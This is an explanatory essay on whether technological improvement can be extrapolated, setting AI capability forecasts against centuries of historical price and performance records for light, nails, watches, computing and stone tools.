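# Can technological progress be assumed to continue? The historical record and what it implies for AI forecasting

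## What does it mean to assume that technology will keep improving?

Technology forecasters estimate what tools will be able to do, at what cost, and by when. They usually gather measurements of a technology's past performance, look for a pattern and extend it forward. Forecasters now apply this method to artificial intelligence (AI), and Ge, Bastani and Bastani point out in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that the results already shape public policy and people's choices of education and career. All such forecasts assume that technology will keep improving, and people disagree sharply about how safe that assumption is.

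One side routinely extends AI trends into the future. In June 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, which tracks the length of software task its models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. That length was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. It now doubles roughly every four months. Anthropic writes that if the trend holds, in 2027 AI systems could complete tasks that take a person weeks.

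Critics call this assumption naive because exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage per period, never lasts. Alberto, in *Something Has Gone Terribly Wrong at Anthropic*, says Silicon Valley has "a mild exponentiality disorder" and cites Gordon Moore, the co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, who said that no exponential is forever but that forever can be delayed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts the critics' premise as "technically true" but calls it nearly useless because it doesn't indicate when the growth will stop.

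Both camps cite COVID-19. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* reports that Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared people who think AI is stagnating with the commentators who ignored the virus's exponential spread in early 2020. Alberto uses the pandemic as an example of exponential growth that stopped when the virus ran out of people to infect. Both are right about the virus, because Schrittwieser is describing the next few doublings and Alberto the eventual limit.

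### Direction, rate and date

Much of the quarrel comes from treating three claims as one:

1. Direction: tools will be better later than they are now.
2. Rate: a measured trend will keep its present rate.
3. Date: a named capability will arrive by a given date.

Williams (2026) draws a similar distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The predictions of imminent superintelligence that he examines each combine a view about the direction of AI progress with a view about its speed and scale. As his title suggests, a person can accept the first and still doubt the second.

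For cars, the direction claim has held up better than the others. A new car today is safer, cleaner and more reliable than one from 1970, so anybody who made the direction claim in 1970 was right. Driving speeds on open roads also rose for decades, but a forecaster who extended that trend would have been wrong, because speeds levelled off near the legal limits. Date claims about cars have fared badly too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every January. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls that "self driving" once meant a family car that would take its owners anywhere without a driver. It now means a taxi service. He still lists flying cars as "forever promised".

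A claim that a technology will arrive by a certain date also needs an agreed test of whether it has arrived, and such a test is harder to write than it looks. Brooks had to add a category to his scorecard for technologies that seem to have arrived but still rely on people behind the scenes to do part of the work. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, thousands of traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for a human to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked junctions. Whether the driverless car had arrived by 2025 depends on whether a car that sometimes needs this kind of help counts as driverless.

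Claims about dates usually depend on claims about rates. Anthropic's twelve-hour figure, doubled three times in a year, would reach 96 hours, or a little over two working weeks, around March 2027. If the doubling time returned to seven months, which Anthropic gives as the earlier pace, it would reach 96 hours around December 2027, though the direction of progress would be the same.

A trend can even keep its rate for decades and still leave the capability people want out of reach. In 2001 a group at IBM used a quantum computer to find the prime factors of 15, a four-bit number. By late 2024 the record was 35 bits. Brooks counts 31 doublings in the size of the number over 23 years and calls the progress "quite exponential". Factoring matters because RSA, an encryption method that protects much online commerce, is secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers. The smallest RSA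 keys in his comparison have 1,024 bits. Brooks says reaching that size could take another 500 years at the historical pace, but dividing the remaining 989 bits by that pace gives more than 700. Better error correction could make both estimates irrelevant, though Brooks doubts that it will reach production within ten years.

### Trends and the curves people draw through them

Improvement, as forecasters need the word, is a rise in what a tool does per unit of cost, labour, time or material, on a stated measure. A trend is a series of measurements of one technology over time, with its direction and rate. To compare trends of different lengths, one converts each into an annual improvement rate, the constant yearly percentage change that would turn the first value into the last:

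annual improvement rate = (last value / first value)^(1/years) − 1

If a machine's output rises from 100 parts an hour to 200 over ten years, it has improved by 2^(1/10) − 1, or 7.2% a year. The rate is below 10% because each year's gain builds on the one before. If the same improvement were measured by the cost per part, and that cost halved over the ten years, the formula would give a fall of 6.7% a year.

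The formula uses only two values, so its result depends heavily on which two are chosen. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the record for the longest suspension bridge span as 176 metres in 1826 and 564 metres in 1929, which is growth of 1.1% a year. The George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres in 1931, and ending the series in that year raises the rate to 1.7%. The assumed shape of the trend also affects how early the bridge seems. Korzekwa compares it with a linear trend of 3.8 metres a year and finds that it came more than a century early, but it came only about 56 years early compared with steady growth of 1.1% a year.

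Most of the difficulty comes from two growth curves, the exponential and the S-curve, or sigmoid. An exponential is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount. An S-curve starts out exponential, passes an inflection point where its yearly gains begin to shrink, and flattens towards a ceiling. Suppose two technologies both start at 1 and begin by doubling every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000.

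| Year | Exponential | S-curve (ceiling 1,000) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 6% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 942 | 94% |

In year 6, a forecaster whose measurements are accurate to within 10% cannot tell which of the two technologies she is looking at. Eight years later, they differ by a factor of 17. Anthropic concedes that its curves may turn out to be S-curves, but thinks a stall is unlikely, partly because it has "not yet seen that curve bend". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the S-curve in the table also hardly bends in its first six years.

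The speed of ships crossing the Atlantic is a historical example. Korzekwa suggests that its growth would have looked exponential to a forecaster at the time when aircraft appeared. Later voyages showed that the growth had been linear, and at that rate ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task AI models can complete, and its data are ambiguous in the same way. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curve shapes to them about equally well. Three of the curves reach month-long tasks at average dates between November 2027 and September 2028, and the fourth, which has a ceiling, almost never reaches them.

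Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's results and placed the inflection point in June 2025. An Astral Codex Ten post lists this estimate first among premature claims that a trend was flattening. For people who do not understand what drives a trend, the same post recommends Lindy's law, the rule that the trend should be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

### What the measurements miss

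Prices are a convenient measure of improvement because people recorded them, but prices alone don't show changes in quality. Suppose a car once cost $20,000 and lasted 100,000 kilometres, and its successor costs $24,000 and lasts 200,000. The price has risen by 20%, but the price per kilometre has fallen by 40%, from 20 cents to 12. A historian who had only the sticker prices would conclude that cars had become worse value.

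Counts of output can instead overstate progress. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic suspects that even this is somewhat high.

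Whether a technology seems to be improving also depends on what is measured. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because, according to Astral Codex Ten, nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. By that measure, aviation has stopped improving, but the record would not change even if an airline halved its cost per passenger-mile. Someone who wants to argue that aircraft have stagnated will therefore pick top speed, while someone who wants to argue the opposite will pick fares.

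AI forecasters face the same choice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark-based estimates of how long a task a model can finish four times out of five are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. The claim about direction holds on either measure, but the claim about rate depends on which measure the forecaster means.

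Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reaches a very different verdict from the same autumn. He scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events), AI researchers and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred. His own figures for a "continuation of trend" were also too low. These results count heavily against assuming a slowdown, but they cover only 18 months of one technology.

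### Which technologies leave records

Forecasters can widen the evidence by looking at what happened to other technologies. A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If 30 of 40 comparable technologies kept improving for another decade, the base rate is 75%, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about a 41st might start by giving it a 75% chance of doing the same.

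The set of technologies with long records has a selection bias, because those technologies are more likely to have improved than technologies in general. People keep measuring a tool for fifty years if they are still using it, and they tend to keep using it because it got better. Nobody compiles a long series for a device abandoned after three years. Suppose inventors launch 100 technologies, 20 survive long enough to leave a record, and 18 of those 20 improve throughout. The base rate of improvement is then 90% among the technologies with records, but 18% among all the technologies launched.

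Rockets are a small, current example. SpaceX's Falcon 9 had flown 46 times when Brooks made his first predictions and 582 times eight years later. He admits he did not foresee this growth of 38% a year. No other modern rocket comes close. Starship, SpaceX's next launcher, had still not reached orbit in January 2026. A forecaster looking for a rocket with plenty of data to study how quickly rockets catch on would find Falcon 9 rather than a more typical rocket.

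Collections of technologies can also be biased in other ways. A researcher who gathers cases to study sudden jumps, for example, will end up with too many jumps. Researchers can avoid these biases by starting with a list of technologies as it stood at some past date, including the failures, and then tracing what became of each. This is slow, and the failures are poorly documented.

### The technological completion conjecture

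"Technology will keep improving" is too vague to test. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) offers a more exact version, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints, and "technology" includes techniques, processes and institutions as well as machines.

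The reasoning is that neglect is temporary. Research funders may ignore a capability for a long time, but instruments and understanding generally keep improving until someone reaches the capability by an indirect route or the direct route takes very little effort. Funding decisions therefore affect the order in which capabilities appear, but not which ones eventually appear.

Bostrom acknowledges that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research continues elsewhere. For readers who find the original too bold, he also gives a weaker version: if development continues across a broad front, it would eventually yield most of the important capabilities.

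The conjecture gives no rate or date. Bostrom defends such long-range claims by arguing that distance does not always make prediction harder. For example, one may have no idea where a traveller will be an hour into her journey but still know that she will have arrived after five hours. This is a fair point, but because the conjecture has no deadline, no finite wait can refute it, and a forecaster cannot derive a date such as 2030 from it without adding a rate from another source.

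The conjecture also depends on its opening condition, and would not apply if research effectively stopped everywhere. Bostrom notes that a person may accept the conjecture and still expect development efforts to cease before the work is complete. Human extinction, one of the four kinds of future his paper considers, would end them. Under the conjecture, a halt in a single field is only a delay. Engineers stopped pushing the airspeed record because nobody would pay for the next step, but progress elsewhere should eventually make a faster aircraft cheap enough to build.

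## How much have tools improved where records run for centuries?

Bostrom's conjecture doesn't give a rate, so a forecaster has to get one from measurements. Economic historians have assembled a few series that run for a century or more. Some track prices, which mostly fall, and others track performance, which mostly rises. To compare them, each can be converted into the yearly growth in what a fixed sum of money or amount of work buys, so that a falling price counts as a gain. The prices below are real, meaning adjusted for general inflation.

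### Seven centuries of light

Artificial light has the longest record. The economist William Nordhaus studied it in the mid-1990s to find out how well official statistics track the cost of living when products change. A lumen, the standard unit of light output, is the same whether it comes from a log or a bulb, whereas a plane ticket and a sea passage are hard to compare. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes his experiments. He burned nine kilograms of firewood, which lasted three hours, and measured its glow with a light meter. He then burned sesame oil in a Roman lamp, where an eggcup of oil lasted all day and gave a brighter light.

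Nordhaus expressed the results as a labour price, the hours an ordinary worker must work to buy a fixed amount of something. He used 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which a modern bulb gives off in 54 minutes. HumanProgress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives his estimate for the Paleolithic as 58 hours of work, most of it gathering wood. By 1800 the labour price was about five hours. The BBC's figures for tallow candles, which burn animal fat, are close to this. Sixty hours of work bought enough candles to burn one for two hours and twenty minutes every evening of the year, which at 13 lumens a candle comes to 5.4 hours per 1,000 lumen-hours. By the early 1990s, with a compact fluorescent bulb, the same light took less than half a second of work.

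The total fall is about 500,000-fold, but only 11-fold of it came before 1800. The remaining fall of more than 40,000-fold took 192 years, a gain of 5.7% a year. A rougher comparison for the ancient rate comes from a WFDD radio programme in which Nordhaus took part. A day's labour bought ten minutes of light in Babylonian times and about five hours with kerosene. That is a 30-fold gain over the roughly 3,600 years between Hammurabi's Babylon and the kerosene lamp, or about 0.1% a year.

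Fouquet and Pearson (2005), in *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, calculated the price of light in Britain by dividing the price of lighting fuel by the energy efficiency of the lamps. In 1300 a kilowatt-hour of fuel cost 38 pence in the money of 2000 and yielded 19 lumen-hours, so light cost 2 pence per lumen-hour, or about £20,000 per million. In 2000 a kilowatt-hour cost 4 pence and yielded 25,000 lumen-hours, or £1.60 per million. A 60-watt bulb lit for four hours an evening gives roughly a million lumen-hours in a year. The paper's published prices differ slightly from these because they are averages over the lamps in use at each date.

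Fouquet and Pearson (2012) explain in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* that the candle prices come from market towns and from the accounts of institutions such as Eton College, Greenwich Hospital and the Navy. The gas prices begin in 1823 and the electricity prices in 1898.

| Period | Price per million lumen-hours | Light per pound | Gain per year | Light per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
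| 1300–1750 | £19,875 to £13,690 | 1.5× | 0.1% | 1.5× |
| 1750–1800 | £13,690 to £6,630 | 2.1× | 1.5% | 1.2× |
| 1800–1850 | £6,630 to £1,175 | 5.6× | 3.5% | 5.3× |
| 1850–1900 | £1,175 to £276 | 4.3× | 2.9% | 2.6× |
| 1900–1950 | £276 to £10 | 28× | 6.9% | 23× |
| 1950–2000 | £10 to £1.70 | 5.9× | 3.6% | 2.2× |

The amount of light a pound could buy tripled in the five centuries before 1800, a gain of 0.22% a year, then grew 3,900-fold in the next two centuries, or 4.2% a year. It took about 315 years to double at the first rate and 17 at the second. The seven-century average of 1.35% a year would have misled anyone who used it in either period.

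Even 0.22% overstates progress before the Industrial Revolution, since most of the threefold gain came after 1750. Light became 23% more expensive between 1500 and 1750, partly because a new tax on candles at the start of the eighteenth century added about 10% to its price. When the price fell after 1750, cheaper fuel contributed more than better lamps.

These early figures are rough. Fouquet and Pearson interpolated some of them and took others from a few institutions in southern England, and they advise readers to trust only the orders of magnitude. But the two periods would still differ greatly if the price for 1300 were wrong by a factor of two. The rate before 1800 would then be 0.08% or 0.36%, far below the later period's 4.2%. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* uses a revised version of the series that starts at £34,000 and reaches £2.15 in 2023. This makes the total fall 16,000-fold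 instead of 12,000-fold, but the average gain is still 1.35% a year.

The rate at which light got cheaper kept changing after 1800 as well. Extending the rate of the previous fifty years in 1900 or 1950 would have correctly predicted that light would get cheaper, but not by how much. In 1900, this method would have predicted a price of £65 in 1950, more than six times the actual £10. In 1950, it would have predicted 36 pence in 2000, when the price was £1.70.

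Nordhaus's labour price of light fell about eleven times further than the British real price over roughly the same two centuries. The main reason is that wages rose, although his series is also American. *Seven centuries of energy services*, an earlier article by Fouquet and Pearson, gives a 15-fold rise in British GDP per head between 1800 and 2000. A labour price therefore reflects both better lamps and higher wages, so the real price is the stricter measure of improvement in the lamps alone.

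The price of light also fell much faster than the prices of the other energy services in Fouquet and Pearson's tables. Since 1750 light has become 8,000 times cheaper, travelling a kilometre 150 times, a unit of mechanical power more than 50 times and a unit of useful heat about 11 times. Transport prices had risen in the seventeenth century, apparently because nobody had clear responsibility for the roads after the church stopped maintaining them. They fell again in the eighteenth century as private toll roads, known as turnpikes, became widespread. Transport prices depend on roads as well as vehicles, so the earlier rise may not mean that carts had got worse.

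### New techniques and the refinement of old ones

Most of the fall in the price of light came from lamps that produced more light per unit of energy. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper fuel and electricity and nearly 1,400 to efficiency. No single kind of lamp improved nearly that much. According to Our World in Data, candles went from 28 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour in 1700 to 80 in 1900, and gas lamps from 68 in 1800 to 880 in 1950. If Britain had still used candles in 2000, at 80 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour, its lighting would have been about 300 times less efficient than it was. With gas lamps at 880, it would have been 28 times less efficient.

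Our World in Data concludes that switching between light sources mattered more than refining them. That holds over the whole period, but a new source was not always much more efficient at first. Early gas lamps were only about twice as efficient as tallow candles, and most of the gain from gas came from a 13-fold improvement over the next century and a half. The electric bulb brought a larger initial gain. In Nordhaus's figures, as HumanProgress gives them, an early gas lamp produced 0.25 lumens per watt and the filament bulb of 1883 produced 2.6. The filament bulb had reached 14 by 1990, while a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced 68.

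Candles improved by 0.5% a year, gas lamps by 1.7% and filament bulbs by 1.6%. Average lighting efficiency in Britain improved by 3.3% a year between 1800 and 2000, about twice as fast as gas lamps, the fastest-improving of the three, because new kinds of lamp replaced older ones. A forecaster who extended the overall trend was therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that someone would invent the next kind of lamp in time to sustain it.

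The national averages look smoother than the inventions behind them because people switched gradually. Gas took from the 1810s until about 1850 to become Britain's dominant source of light. Even then, the cost of installing pipes kept many households from using it until the 1890s, when companies introduced coin-operated meters. Poorer families bought kerosene lamps instead. Part of the rise in the averages therefore reflects how quickly households adopted lighting that already existed.

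A better technique can also look worse on a particular measure. The average price of energy for lighting rose from 6 to 10 pence per kilowatt-hour between 1900 and 1950 because electricity was so expensive at first, yet the price of light itself fell 28-fold. Heating efficiency fell from 13.5% in 1500 to 11% in 1750 as households moved from open hearths to fireplaces. Chimneys wasted heat but carried smoke out of the room, which made it bearable to burn coal, a far cheaper fuel than wood.

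Refinement seems to have mattered even more in cotton spinning than in gas lighting. Contemporaries boasted that a spinner could produce as much yarn in a day as the old methods had yielded in a year, a gain of some 300-fold. Maw (2021), in *After the great inventions*, argues that historians have overstated the gains from the move from hand to machine, and that larger gains came afterwards, when the machines became bigger and faster and needed fewer workers. The eighteenth-century inventions of James Hargreaves, Richard Arkwright and Samuel Crompton made those later gains possible, but they are a poor guide to when the gains would arrive.

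### Watches, pistols and sailing ships

Some tools were improving steadily well before factories existed. Adam Smith thought watch prices might have fallen by as much as 95% over the century before he wrote, or 3% a year. To test this, Kelly and Ó Gráda (2016), in *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution*, collected the values of more than 3,200 stolen watches from trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, between 1685 and 1810. In nearly every category the real price fell by 1.3% a year, which is about 75% over a century, or fivefold over the 125 years. After adjusting for better quality, they estimate that prices fell by 87% per century, or about 2% a year, which is still slower than Smith thought.

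Owners could misjudge the value of a stolen watch, so the reported values may differ from shop prices. These errors would distort the trend only if they grew or shrank over the period. They seem unlikely to explain a fivefold fall, given the thousands of cases and the similar results across categories.

Guns became cheaper at about the same rate even earlier. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman, 2011) compares the price of English pistols with that of spades. Both contain iron and a metalworker's labour, so dividing one price by the other removes much of the effect of changing wages and iron prices. Relative to spades, pistols became 83% cheaper between 1556 and 1706, a fall of 1.2% a year. A separate estimate that controls for the costs of production implies that productivity in weapons manufacture grew by 0.8 to 1.1% a year.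 Western Europe's rulers had reason to want cheaper guns because they fought each other constantly. The price comparison leaves out any change in how well the guns shot, so it may understate the improvement.

The pistol series overlaps with the two and a half centuries in which English light became more expensive. In the same country and currency, one technology therefore improved about sixfold in 150 years while another got worse. A single figure for technological progress before 1800 would hide this difference, and the light series alone would make the period seem more stagnant than it was.

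British sailing ships became faster, although economic historians long believed that sailing ships had also stagnated. *Speed under Sail, 1750–1830*, by Kelly and Ó Gráda, uses the daily logs of ships of the British and Dutch navies and East India Companies to compare speeds in similar winds, which separates improvements in the ships from luck with the weather. In moderate to strong winds, the average speed of British ships rose by nearly a third, or between 0.3 and 0.4% a year. A later version, *Speed under Sail during the Early Industrial Revolution*, dates the rise to after the 1770s. It began with the copper plating of hulls in the 1780s and probably continued through better sails, rigging and hulls, which let crews set more sail safely. The yearly gain was too small for any captain to notice, and historians missed the total until someone compiled the logs.

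### Why nails stopped getting cheaper

Nails are the best long record of an ordinary tool. A nail from the late seventeenth century would look familiar to a carpenter today, so changes in quality hardly distort its price. Over the same period, manufacturing moved from hand tools to factories driven by water, then steam, then electricity, and steel replaced iron. *The Price of Nails since 1695* (Sichel, 2022) found that nails accounted for 0.4% of American GDP in 1810, about the same share as household purchases of personal computers today. The real price of nails fell to a tenth of its late eighteenth-century level by the middle of the twentieth century, largely because of productivity growth in manufacturing (NBER, *Tracking the Price of Nails since 1695*, 2022). If the fall is dated from 1790 to 1950, it averaged 1.4% a year.

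*The Price of Nails since 1695*, an earlier set of slides by Sichel (2021), reports that the number of nails produced per minute of a worker's time rose by a factor of 3,500. This is about 2.5% a year if averaged over the whole period since 1695. A simplified example helps to reconcile this rise with the tenfold fall in price. Suppose a handmade nail costs 10 pence, 9 for labour and 1 for iron. If labour becomes 3,500 times more productive while wages and iron prices stay the same, the labour in each nail costs about 0.0026 pence, and the price of the nail falls tenfold, to just over 1 penny. Another 3,500-fold gain would make almost no difference to the price, because nearly all of the remaining cost is iron.

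The real price of nails has risen since the middle of the twentieth century. Sichel attributes this partly to rising materials prices, as one would expect once most of the labour is gone, and partly to a shift towards specialty nails after imports began to compete with domestic ones. Specialty nails may be worth their higher price, so some of the increase reflects a change in what people buy rather than a loss of efficiency.

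Nail guns also offset part of the rise in nail prices since 1950, according to Sichel, but not all of it. They save carpenters time, which is part of the cost of fixing two pieces of wood together. A forecaster in 1950 who applied Lindy's law to about a century and a half of falling prices would have expected the fall to last about as long again, but it was already ending.

### Computing before and after the Second World War

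Computing is the extreme case in the other direction. Nordhaus (2007) estimated in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. The higher figure is about 45 times the lower because the estimate depends on the standard of comparison. Over the century and a half that the study covers, however, the two figures imply similar gains of about 21% and 24% a year, because even a large difference in the total changes the annual rate little when growth compounds for that long.

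Progress in computing sped up sharply around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones, so no single growth rate describes the whole period. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) estimates that computing improved by perhaps a factor of ten in the century before the war, or 2.3% a year. From 1900 to the early 2000s, it finds a gain of 1 to 5 trillion times, or 30 to 35% a year. Even if the whole tenfold gain came after 1900, computing must have improved at least 100 billion-fold in the six decades after 1940, or about 50% a year.

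Studies of computer prices are consistent with a gain of 50% a year, which is equivalent to a 33% fall in price. The more recent studies that Nordhaus cites found prices falling by 25 to 45% a year. A forecaster in 1940 had a century of accurate data in which calculating machines had improved about as fast as nail-making, and those data would have been almost useless for predicting the next decade.

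### The rates compared

The table lists the series from slowest to fastest. The annual gains for watches and for computing since 1900 come directly from the studies, and the rest are calculated from the totals and dates.

| Technology | Measure | Period | Total gain | Gain per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nails | Nails per real dollar | Since about 1950 | Loss | Below 0% | Sichel |
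| Light, Britain | Light per real pound | 1300–1800 | 3× | 0.2% | Fouquet and Pearson |
| Sailing ships | Speed in moderate to strong wind | 1750–1830 | Nearly 1.3× | 0.3–0.4% | Kelly and Ó Gráda |
| Heating, Britain | Useful heat per real pound | 1750–2000 | 11× | 1.0% | Fouquet and Pearson |
| Pistols, England | Price relative to spades | 1556–1706 | 6× | 1.2% | Hoffman |
| Watches, London | Watches per real pound, quality ignored | 1685–1810 | 5× | 1.3% | Kelly and Ó Gráda |
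| Nails | Nails per real dollar | About 1790–1950 | 10× | 1.4% | NBER |
| Mechanical power, Britain | Power per real pound | 1750–2000 | 56× | 1.6% | Fouquet and Pearson |
| Passenger transport, Britain | Distance per real pound | 1750–2000 | 150× | 2.0% | Fouquet and Pearson |
| Computing | Efficiency | Century before the Second World War | About 10× | 2.3% | Nordhaus |
| Nails | Nails per minute of work | Since 1695 | 3,500× | 2.5% | Sichel |
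| Light, Britain | Light per real pound | 1800–2000 | 3,900× | 4.2% | Fouquet and Pearson |
| Light, United States | Light per hour of work | 1800–1992 | Over 40,000× | 5.7% | Nordhaus, via the BBC |
| Computing | Performance per real dollar or hour of work | 1900 to early 2000s | 1–5 trillion× | 30–35% | Nordhaus |

The claim about direction holds well from 1750 onwards, except for nails. Before 1750 it holds less well than the table suggests, because the light series doesn't show a long rise in price between two falls, and heating became 40% more expensive between 1500 and 1750. Comparisons over a century or more also miss shorter pauses. For example, the price of mechanical power in Britain was the same in 1850 as in 1800.

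The table gives much less support to any particular rate. Most of the gains are between 1 and 2.5% a year, and at those rates a tool takes about 30 to 70 years to become twice as good. Computing improved more than ten times as fast, so a forecast depends heavily on whether the forecaster thinks the technology is more like computers or watches. A technology's own past does not settle the question either, since the rate of improvement in both lighting and computing rose about twentyfold when new techniques arrived, while progress in nails reversed.

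These tools are also far from typical. Watches left a record because thieves stole them and courts wrote down their value, and candles left one because wealthy colleges bought them for centuries and kept the accounts. Nearly all the series come from Britain or the United States, which industrialised early and stayed rich. Among the surviving records, Nordhaus chose light to show what price statistics were missing, and Kelly and Ó Gráda chose watches because Smith had made them his main example of progress, so both studies were likely to find large gains.

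Sichel, by contrast, chose nails because they are basic and their design has hardly changed. Nails are probably the closest thing in the table to an ordinary tool, and they are the one item whose price stopped falling, though one case cannot show how common that is. The table omits tools that went out of use without leaving a price series, and nobody knows how fast those tools were improving when people gave them up.

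## Was improvement normal before the industrial era?

Continuous price records for tools go back about 700 years at most. For earlier periods, the best evidence is stone tools, which survive regardless of how well they worked. Archaeologists therefore find stagnant designs as well as successful ones, which avoids some of the selection bias in the price series.

### Three million years of stone tools

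The Acheulean handaxe is a large stone with flakes struck off both sides to leave a sharp edge. According to *The earliest elephant-bone tool from Europe*, handaxes appeared in eastern Africa about 1.95 million years ago and may have stayed in use until 200,000 to 100,000 years ago. That would be at least 1.75 million years, or about 70,000 generations.

Archaeologists disagree about whether handaxes got better during that time. One view, which *High handaxe symmetry at the beginning of the European Acheulian* traces to the prehistorian Gabriel de Mortillet, is that they became more symmetrical as their makers became more intelligent. Critics reply that there was no such trend, or that it came from copying errors or from how people used the tools. *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago* reports that early East African handaxes varied considerably over short periods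 without becoming more advanced. Their design depended mainly on the available stone and what people did at each site. Late handaxes do differ from early ones, but *The earliest elephant-bone tool from Europe* describes two fairly stable periods with a "step change" between them rather than steady improvement.

Handaxe makers may not have been building on each other's work. Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016), in *The acheulean handaxe*, propose that genes partly controlled the tool's form, as they partly control a bird's song. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* argues that individuals could have worked out the early techniques for themselves. If either is right, the long standstill in handaxe design is better evidence about the minds of earlier human species than about how technology develops among people who learn from their predecessors.

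Cutting edge per gram of stone is a more direct measure of improvement. For *Identifying Major Transitions in the Evolution of Lithic Cutting Edge Production Rates*, Muller and Clarkson (2016) had an expert and an intermediate toolmaker reproduce eight ancient techniques on 44 pieces of flint. They measured the sharp edge of every flake larger than two centimetres and divided the total by the weight of the original stones. Techniques from the Oldowan, a stone industry that began about 2.6 million years ago, gave 16.1 millimetres of edge per gram. Techniques that first appeared in the Middle Palaeolithic, the time of the Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*, gave 21.2, and later ones gave 24.2. The total gain is 51%, or about 0.000016% a year, a rate at which the yield would take more than four million years to double.

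Most of the gain had come by the Middle Palaeolithic, and the later rise was too small to be statistically significant. The expert got 26.1 millimetres of cutting edge per gram from a Middle Palaeolithic method of striking long blades, slightly more than from the best of the later techniques. But the experiment used modern people with copper-headed hammers, so the results show what each technique could yield, not what ancient toolmakers got from it. *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* measured excavated tools from the eastern Mediterranean and did find a major increase during the Upper Palaeolithic, when people began making very small blades.

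In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) estimated when toolmakers started to accumulate knowledge across generations. For *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, they had used published descriptions to record which of 33 techniques went into tools from 100 archaeological sites. They compared the number of steps involved with baselines for what is possible without accumulated knowledge, which came from tools made by other primates, by inexperienced humans and by random flaking. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that toolmaking took one to six steps from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, within the range of these baselines. It took four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 afterwards. Paige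 and Perreault therefore date rapid accumulation to around 600,000 years ago.

That date is uncertain. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, compared 1,197 collections of tools and concluded that people relied on some accumulated knowledge by about two million years ago. He thought a later acceleration most likely fell within the past million years, but warned that uncertain site ages and the larger number of recent sites could affect the result. A procedure with more steps is also not necessarily better. The number of steps shows when toolmakers began to build on earlier work, but Muller and Clarkson's measurements suggest that this gave them little extra cutting edge.

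### England from 1250

For the last few centuries before industrialisation, economists can estimate the productivity of a whole country, meaning the output it gets from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, did so for England from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population. When more people work the same land, each extra worker adds less, so wages fall unless productivity rises. In their simplest version:

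log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.70 × log population

The figure of 0.70 was estimated from the Black Death, which killed much of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Bouscasse and colleagues compared wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s. If the population halves and productivity stays the same, the formula predicts a 62% rise in wages. A larger rise would mean that productivity had grown, and a smaller one would mean that it had fallen.

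Between 1300 and 1450 the English population halved, and wages rose substantially. By 1630 both were back almost exactly to their 1300 levels, so productivity had apparently not grown in three centuries. Over the following decades population and wages began to rise together, which under the formula is possible only if productivity rose.

Changing the details of the model barely affects the dates but does affect the growth rates. The table gives average productivity growth per decade in three versions of the model.

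| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | From about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital, and land equally important throughout | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

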